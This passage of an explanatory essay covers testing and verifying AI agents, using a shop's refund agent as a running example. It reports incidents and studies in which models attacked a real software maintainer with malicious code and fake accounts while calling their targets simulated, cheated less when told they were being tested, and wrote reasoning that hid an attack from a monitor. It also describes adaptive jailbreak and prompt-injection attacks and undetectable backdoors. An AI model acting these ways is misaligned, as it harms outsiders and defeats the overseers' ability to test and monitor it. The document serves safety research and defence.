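Since the bank can't find the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues look for ways to disable it without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the company used them, although producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training alone. It could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive that. It could also add random noise to each application before the model reads it. The noise destroys the company's small changes if the bank knows roughly how large they are, but a company that knows how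 much noise to expect can make its changes bigger.

### People who search for failures

Most attackers have no secret key, but they can send many messages and learn from the replies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to break its own rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

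Most of these defenses stopped almost every attack in their developers' reported tests. Many of those tests used a fixed list of known attacks, or automatic methods that were not tailored to the particular defense. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and repeatedly revised them based on the results. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defenses. Against two defenses that mark or repeat the trusted instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1 percent with the fixed attacks to over 95 percent with the adapted ones. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 entrants, who together beat every scenario, including those in which the fixed attacks had never worked.

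The 1 percent and the 95 percent can both be accurate because they measure different things. The 1 percent is the share of an old list of attacks that still work, and the 95 percent is how often a determined opponent with plenty of computing power gets through. Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on that power, as is usual in security research, so their results show that the defenses can fail but not how much computing power an attacker needs. The shop can't use either number to predict what share of its refunds will go wrong, because that depends on how many of its customers are thieves.

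A thief needs only one message that works, and can reuse it or post it for others. A wording that the shop never tested may then arrive hundreds of times a day, which is the jump from ε to δ that Srivastava describes. The shop will learn more from hiring people to attack its agent than from running a fixed list of tests. But if the people it hires fail, the shop knows only that they failed with the time and money they had.

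### Models that recognize a test

A measured rate can also be wrong when customers send the same messages as the testers, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested and may behave differently. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model attacked a real person while describing its targets as simulated. It submitted malicious code to an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)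 reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs, all with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident to test whether better information would have stopped the attack. When a task outgrows the text a model can process at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, while a second model made up the result of every tool call so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the original model direct questions about the situation.

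After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. The team then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 31 percent).

Mythos 5 and most of the other models in the replay would have done well on an evaluation consisting only of questions. Six of the seven often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would hurt real people. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the six showed little or no gap between answer and action.

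Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios to measure how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it stated when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
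| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it ran into obstacles or expected to, such as having no way to open an account. Its rate might rise where an attack is easier.

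Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but it and the other recent Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs, and identified the test's purpose 45 percent of the time when the team asked afterwards. The drop from 60 percent to zero could therefore reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues decline to attribute it to alignment.

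GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent may instead be too high for real use. In 89 percent of its runs, the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on a network it believed was real. The attacks were still outside its assigned task.

Models are recognizing tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published report on the model. The company's auditors used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal state during tests. They judged that in 43 percent of transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this affect a real choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 percent. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how the choices changed, so readers can't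 tell how much to adjust the other results.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. In some runs, a line at the top of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used a single environment and only the added line that had looked most revealing in earlier work. Models may also behave differently when they work out that they are in a test than when the prompt tells them.

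If those rates did hold generally, a test could understate how often a model cheats in real use. In the gift card case, the model cheats 7 percent of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 34 percent when it thinks the task is real. Suppose it recognizes 80 percent of tests and mistakes 1 percent of real tasks for tests. Testers would measure a cheating rate of 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%, or 12.4 percent. In real use the rate would be 0.01 × 7% + 0.99 × 34%, or 33.7 percent.

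### Bringing tests closer to real use

Developers tend to combine several methods to narrow these gaps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits that try to provoke failures, along with the weaknesses of each.

Testers can make tests more realistic so that a model is less likely to recognize them. The simulator in AISI's work can return to an earlier point and try again, and *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that it sometimes did so after the model had spotted a mistake. This makes it safer to assume the model can't tell a test from real work, but testers still have to assume they know which clues give a test away. A model may also notice a clue without writing about it. In the replay, GPT-6 Astra recognized the simulation so often that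 the team left it out of the main results. Complete realism can also be dangerous. In July, AISI's test had a real internet connection, and the model used it.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it is in one. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real work, and Mythos 5 made them while attacking a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take misbehavior in a test seriously even when the model wrote that nothing is real.

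Another approach is to build the test from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking people's conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. The researchers used this to predict how often the new model would produce various kinds of disallowed content after release. The predictions were more accurate than those from a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories. These included all 4 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but only 2 of the 5 where it changed less. When the rate changed little, a simple guess that it would stay the same was also hard to beat, and the simulation did better than that guess in 3 of 9 such categories.

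When testers replay recorded customer conversations with a new model, the messages are real and testers don't have to guess what people will ask. But they have to assume that next month's users will resemble last month's, which fails when gift-card orders arrive in January or a thief tries something new. A new product has no recorded conversations to sample. The opening of each conversation also includes the older model's replies, and the new model might have taken the conversation in a different direction. Testing an agent also requires simulated tools, because the real ones would pay last year's refunds again, and the agent may recognize from the simulated tools that it is being tested.

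Testers with access to a model's internals have less need to trust what it writes. The 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 came from internal readings, which can pick up a suspicion that never appears in the text. But testers then rely on the readings being right and on having looked for the right thing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that some misbehavior may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects.

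Measuring failures after release avoids extrapolating from a test, at least for the period measured. The shop can have people check a random sample of last week's refunds, then use the same statistics to estimate the failure rate for last week's real customers. It still needs a grader that recognizes the failures, and it has to assume that next week will be similar. It also discovers overpayments only after the money has been paid out.

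Large searches of past records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

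That last search relied on a model to recognize bad actions it read about. Anthropic's routine monitor reviews transcripts afterwards. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, it would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents, because Mythos 5's written reasoning made the attack look like a legitimate part of the exercise.

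## Can a trained network itself be proved to behave?

For some small networks and narrow properties, yes, and such a proof doesn't depend on how closely a test resembles real use.

A verifier is a program that takes a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs, and an allowed range for the output. It tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output in that range. If the claim is false, the verifier should find a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output falls outside the range.

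### Bounds by hand

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify on paper:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged (the neuron is "on") and turn a negative number into 0 (the neuron is "off"). Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

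The simplest method is interval propagation, which works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

- x1 − x2 is lowest when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, and highest the other way round, so it lies between −1 and 1.
- h1 replaces negative values with 0, so it lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h2.
- y is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that y is at most 2, but the true maximum is 1, because the network computes the distance between x1 and x2. h1 reaches 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and h2 is then 0. Interval propagation gives a looser bound because it treats h1 and h2 as independent.

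In a larger network, the upper bound of a weighted sum is computed from the highest value of every input with a positive weight and the lowest value of every input with a negative one. This is fast, and the resulting interval always contains the true range. But if the interval is too wide to give a definite answer, the verifier has to return "unknown". The excess width also grows with the number of layers. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced some tighter bounds with intervals inside networks that recognize handwritten digits. This changed the final bounds by up to 6 with four layers and by nearly 800 with six.

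Tighter methods record how each neuron depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1) / 2. So h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2, and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1) / 2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x1 and x2 cancel, leaving y ≤ 1. The strongest current verifiers rely on straight-line bounds like these, but in most networks these bounds are somewhat loose too.

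### Splitting into cases

An exact solver removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is 0 and y is x1 − x2. If x2 is larger, then h1 is 0 and y is x2 − x1. In both cases y is at most 1. The three-case proof for the refund function works the same way. Within each case every neuron is fixed as on or off, so the network is a linear formula and the solver can find its maximum quickly.

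A solver can also split the inputs. Cutting the ranges of x1 and x2 in half gives four boxes, and interval propagation now proves y ≤ 1 in each. When both inputs are between 0 and 0.5, for example, h1 and h2 are each at most 0.5.

Both kinds of splitting can produce an enormous number of cases. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of on and off. Halving the range of every input makes 32 boxes for 5 inputs, but about 10^925 for a small color picture with 3,072 values. Solvers therefore split only where the bounds are too loose, and stop working on a case once the bounds settle it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. For instance, one can build a network from a logical formula so that verifying the network requires finding out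 whether the formula has a solution.

### Proofs about collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's decisions originally came from a table of over 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs describing the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft, and it scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests couldn't rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

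Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also proved a property about a distant, much slower intruder for 41 networks, which took over four days and 1.5 million splits, but it timed out on the other four. The number of splits was still far below 2^300 because fixing about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine all the others.

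One property turned out to be a poor specification. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the advice with the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow, and Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The behavior was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, which may have been a turn.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, including those that Reluplex had left open, within a limit of 116 seconds per query. Reluplex had needed about ten days in total for the queries it settled, although it ran on older hardware.

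### What verifiers can do now

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the competition's main track, or 94 percent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. That percentage depends on the choice of queries, since nearly a third came from one benchmark with very small networks. Its results on six benchmarks show the range:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
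|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state within stated limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a region around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets a rule throughout a region of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
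| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the table, VGGNet16, wasn't the hardest to verify. Each VGGNet16 query concerns one photograph and changes to some or all of its pixels. If the changes are small enough, most neurons stay on or stay off across all of them, so the solver has few separate cases to check. But each proof covers only one photograph, while the proofs about aircraft and controllers cover whole regions of operation for tiny networks.

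The sentence classifiers are closest to the shop's problem. They have to recognize, for example, when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a small network classifies them. The verifier checks every point in a box that contains the numbers for several paraphrases of a sentence. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample isn't necessarily a message somebody could send. The proof doesn't check how the language model produces the numbers, so it doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

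Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One image classifier in the competition labeled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 percent kept their correct label when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255. For a version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. In the competition, the tool NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, far more than any other tool. Ladner and colleagues caution that false proofs may go undetected on this benchmark, because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The organizers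 hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. For now, relying on a proof means trusting the whole verifier.

AI is also helping to write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to create Vibecheck in two months. It finished second, settling 3,108 queries with no incorrect answers.

### Why language models are still out of reach

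Qwen3-32B, the open language model from the second section, has over 200 times as many weights as VGGNet16. It has about 400,000 times as many as the vision transformers, which are a better comparison because language models are also transformers. Memory alone is an obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights, which took up 4 gigabytes, but the computation needed nearly 27 gigabytes. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each needed, but in deeper networks this method made the bounds looser.

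So far, researchers have proved properties of parts of old language models. One such model is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives proven bounds on attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, in GPT-2's first two layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff examined one layer at a time because, they state, verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

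Researchers wanted to know whether the sparse autoencoders used to interpret a model really match it. They considered a set of internal states around each test sentence, based on replacing words with synonyms, and bounded how far the autoencoder's reconstruction could be from a layer's state. For an early layer of GPT-2, they typically proved that no number in the reconstruction was off by more than 1. But swapping in synonyms changed the model's own state by about that much, and the bounds were worse for later layers. Retraining one autoencoder cut the bound by about 90 percent. Even then, they could prove only that two or three of its 20 most active features would remain among the top 20.

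A poor match could mislead someone monitoring a model through such features. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen were about pathogens, but after a small change in wording, the main features were about workplace culture.

Text inputs are also hard to describe. A verifier can describe a region of pictures by giving a lowest and highest value for each pixel, but the set of messages a customer might send has no such description. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that without a compact description of the inputs, a verifier that can only run the model must in the worst case try all of them. The shop might be able to describe a form with fixed wording and a blank for the order number, but it would have little need for a language model to process that form.

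### "Harmless" has no formula

Even a verifier that could handle a model of any size would need a specification. The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because each network has five outputs with fixed meanings, so "never advise clear of conflict" is a comparison between five numbers. The shop could write a similar rule for its payment tool, such as a limit of 100 on the amount in a single request. But there is no formula for calculating harmlessness or kindness from the tokens.

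The shop could train a second network to classify replies as harmful or harmless and use that as the specification. The proof would then show that the agent never writes anything the classifier labels harmful. If the classifier mislabeled a reply, the proof would contain the same error, and a search for counterexamples would tend to find the classifier's mistakes as well as the agent's.

### Certificates from sampling

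Some methods give a mathematical guarantee about a network just by running it many times. They therefore work on networks of any size, but the guarantees are narrower than they may sound.

A well-known method for images is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier and build a new one from it. The new classifier adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the old classifier on each noisy copy, and gives the most common answer. If the old classifier gives that answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change to the picture smaller than

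R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the new classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

Intuitively, if nearly all the noisy copies get the same answer, a small shift of the picture changes the distribution of copies only slightly, so most of the new copies still get that answer. Testers can't know p, the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, exactly, so they use a lower confidence limit from the samples, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and only near one picture. It doesn't show that the answer is right.

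On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified that the answers for 49 percent of test images would stay correct under any change smaller than 0.5. A change of that size could alter one pixel value by half its range, or each of the 150,528 values by about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The method doesn't transfer directly to text, because adding a little noise to a word usually doesn't produce another word. Some versions instead delete or replace random words, and certify that the answer will hold if a limited number of words are changed.

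*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) bounds the probability that a model's reply to one fixed prompt is harmful, as judged by a given classifier. The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling, like the zero-failure bound in the third section. If 1,000 replies to the torn-jacket message include no overpayment, the probability of an overpayment in reply to that message is at most 0.53 percent, with 99 percent confidence. The bound doesn't cover other messages.

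Their lower bound is certain, so it needs no confidence level. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a search finds two different replies that overpay, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0004, the total probability of an overpayment is at least 0.0014. The researchers guide the search by pushing the model's internal state in a direction associated with harmful replies. If this guidance is poor, the search finds fewer such replies, but the bound remains valid.

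The search can therefore prove a lower bound on how likely a model is to do harm on a given prompt. The harmful replies it hasn't found could have any probability, so even a very low bound doesn't prove that the model is safe.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

The proof for the tiny network at the start of this section is very short once you notice that the network computes a distance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use this kind of understanding in proofs about real but very small transformers. They trained 151 of these models to output the largest of several numbers, and wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

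Each input consists of four numbers from a vocabulary of 64, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer could run the model on all of them to get its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A proof that ignores how the model works can be much shorter, but its bound on accuracy will be loose. The team tried 102 proof strategies between these extremes. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave a tighter bound.

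The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them being in the same direction, which gives a total error of 1. If the errors are independent, they usually partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. The proof can't assume this cancellation, so its bounds become looser with every layer.

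The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, estimates a network's typical output instead of seeking a worst-case guarantee. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

As an example, suppose the tiny network's inputs, x1 and x2, are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their difference follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √2. If z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of max(0, z) is s / √(2π). Here, that gives h1 and h2 an average of 0.564 each, so the average of y is 1.128. Estimating that average from 1,000 random inputs instead would typically give an error of about 0.03.

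If the network had another layer, the averages would not be enough, because that layer's output would also depend on the fact that h1 and h2 are never both above zero. The method therefore also tracks variances, covariances, and higher-order quantities that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. It passes these from layer to layer and drops those above a chosen order. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

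In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling with the same amount of computing, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events, where sampling is least practical. Wu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the method needs less computing than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

However, these networks were all untrained, with random weights, and the theorem concerns the average error over such networks. Training creates structure that a random network lacks. The inputs also came from a bell curve, whereas nobody has a formula for the distribution of customer messages. The result shows that sampling isn't always the best way to estimate a network's behavior, but the shop can't yet use the method on its agent.

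### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to get guarantees for much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The paper's co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote *Reluplex*.

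Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used testing library Hypothesis, criticizes such plans in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He values formal verification as one method among several, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do. He argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verifiers. He also objects that many proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, which in his view makes their conclusions irrelevant.

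He is right about the size of today's language models, as the work on GPT-2 confirms. The point about rounding is fair, but "irrelevant" is too strong. Some verifiers include rounding in their bounds, and a property that holds by a comfortable margin will usually still hold after rounding. The competition's organizers still had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding could change the verdict.

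Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the world model is harder to answer. He argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort on listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't cause trouble. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know enough about the body to write that specification, and he estimates that writing it would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It would be easy to prove that a machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list, but a harmful sequence might not be on the list.

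Andrew Dickson makes a related argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world also needs an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Engineers have models and measurements that are good enough for a bridge, but nobody has them for a human body or a society.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism in their position paper. They state their guarantees relative to the world model, and a guarantee can limit the probability of harm instead of promising that harm is impossible. The world model can also include uncertainty about what it leaves out. This answers the objection that they expect certainty about the physical world. It is a weaker answer to the objection that they have moved the problem into the world model, because if the model omits something important,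 the calculated probability may be wrong too.

In their framework, the verifier could also check each plan or program that the network produces, without having to verify the network's billions of weights. Such a plan or program is usually far smaller than the network.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people could avoid the risks of general AI by using AI only to write verified software. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at many tasks. He adds that a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent once somebody writes a loop that prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer.

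One benchmark in the 2026 competition includes every part of the framework on a small scale. A network of a few hundred parameters combines a drone's controller with a small network that imitates how the drone moves in two dimensions. This small network is the world model, and the specification is a mathematical condition for stable flight. Two verifiers settled all 80 queries, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs hold for the world model, so engineers still have to fly a real drone to measure how closely it matches the model.

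## What can be guaranteed by limiting an agent's inputs, tools and permissions?

Nobody can yet prove much about the model inside the shop's refund agent, but the shop controls the software around it. That software determines which text reaches the model and what happens to the model's output. If the shop restricts the inputs enough, it can test every one. It can also restrict the agent's actions, so that some are impossible whatever the model writes.

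### Testing every input

Suppose the shop replaces its complaint box with a form. The form has four menus, for the type of item, the fault, the price range and the amount already refunded, and each menu has ten options, so there are 10^4, or 10,000, possible inputs. If the shop also fixes the model version, sets the temperature to zero and uses deterministic software, each input always gives the same output. At 10 cents a trial, the shop can run all 10,000 for $1,000 and check every answer. This proves how the agent will respond to every possible form, and the proof still holds if the mix of forms changes, as it might during a rush of returns in January.

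Once the shop has checked the 10,000 answers, though, it could store them in a table and stop using the model. People want a language model for messages that nobody listed in advance, and there are far too many of those to test. A text box that accepts 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 100,000^20, or 10^100, different entries.

The menus also restrict only what the customer writes. If the agent looks up the order and reads a delivery note from the courier, the note becomes part of the model's input, and the courier can write anything in it, including a prompt injection. The possible inputs then include every text that any tool might return, so instead of 10,000 there are as many as there would be without the form.

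The shop can't just train the model to ignore every outside instruction. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents need some of these instructions. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation. An agent summarizing a bug report may find that the report depends on a second one, and write a better summary by reading both. Whether such a change of plan is welcome depends on who wrote the text that prompted it and how far the agent departs from its task. Current agents have no reliable record of who wrote the text they read.

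### Why instructions and filters are not enough

The shop's rule, "never refund more than $100", is also an input. The software joins it to the customer's message and the tool results, and the network processes the whole sequence with the same weights. A better instruction can therefore make a $140 refund rarer, but it can't guarantee that the agent never issues one.

Many companies add a filter, a second model that reads each message and blocks the suspicious ones. Like any model, the filter sometimes fails. If it stops 99 percent of hostile messages and the shop receives 1,000, about ten get through. Christodorescu and colleagues compare such a filter with a feature of ordinary processors that marks parts of memory as data, so that the processor never runs their contents as code. Security engineers have built a lot on that feature because it always works. They could build much less on one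 that worked 99 percent of the time, because attackers would concentrate on the remaining 1 percent.

A better filter would let fewer messages through, but there is a theoretical limit to how good a filter can be. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are encoded messages that anyone can recover, but only by doing a set number of calculations in sequence. Extra computers don't help, because each calculation needs the result of the one before. If the model has enough computing time to recover the message and the filter does not, the filter can't distinguish a harmful prompt from a harmless one. The paper also proves that filtering a model's outputs is intractable in one natural setting.

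The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that the filter has less computing time than the model, and that the model decodes such messages. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that any particular commercial model is one. The proof doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, but such a filter would be expensive, and the shop would have no more reason to trust it than to trust the model.

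The shop's rule about money is much easier to check than whether text is harmful. However a customer disguises a message, the agent can pay only by sending the payment tool an amount, and ordinary code can compare that amount with 100. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This is reasonable for harmful text, because the filter has to work out what a message means.

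### A guard on the payment tool

A guard is ordinary code that every proposed action must pass before the system carries it out. Computer security has used the idea since 1972, when James Anderson described it as a "reference monitor" in a report for the US Air Force. Anderson set three requirements for the guard: every action must go through it, outsiders must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to check completely.

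The shop's guard can reuse the refund function from the first section:

```
guard(order, amount):                   # whole cents, one request at a time
    paid  = refunds_on(order)           # read from the payment records
    today = refunds_since_midnight()
    if refund(paid, amount) == 0:    reject
    if amount > DAILY_CAP - today:   reject
    pay(order, amount)                  # also records the payment
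```

Setting aside the daily cap for now, we can show that refunds on an order never total more than $100. A new order has no refunds. Each time the agent requests one, the refund function either rejects the request, leaving the total unchanged, or approves it after checking that the new total is at most $100. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests, in any sequence.

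The argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model is confused, a customer has manipulated it, or it has a backdoor that no test could find. It also holds after the shop replaces the model, whereas the shop would have to repeat an evaluation. A structural guarantee is a property that a system's design enforces whatever the model outputs.

The guard handles one request at a time, so two simultaneous requests can no longer both read a total of zero, as they could in the original function. The guarantee still depends on the payment records being accurate and on the guarded tool being the agent's only way to move money. If the agent can also issue gift cards, the shop needs to guard those too.

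Even a perfectly enforced limit of $100 per order would let the agent wrongly refund $99 on each of 1,000 orders, losing the shop $99,000. The guard's last check therefore caps total refunds at $5,000 a day. The agent can make 50 of these $99 payments, for a total of $4,950, and the guard rejects the 51st. The shop then knows the most it can lose in a day through this tool, but not how much it will lose.

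The cap can also stop legitimate refunds. If honest claims normally come to $3,000 a day, customers won't notice it, but in January they may reach $5,000 by noon, and employees will have to handle the rest. The guard can't decide where to set the cap, so the shop has to weigh those delays against the possible loss.

The daily cap needs a running total, so the guard has to remember earlier actions. *Tether* (2026) presents a general guard whose rules can depend on an agent's earlier actions, and gives machine-checked proofs about the rule engine. Large companies have started to sell guards too. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an Amazon service that uses automated reasoning to block any tool call that violates a customer's policies.

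### Restricting the output to a grammar

A guard rejects a bad request after the model has written it, but software can also prevent the model from writing certain requests. The programmers supply a grammar, an exact description of the permitted outputs. Before each token is sampled, the software works out which tokens could continue a permitted output and sets the probability of all the others to zero.

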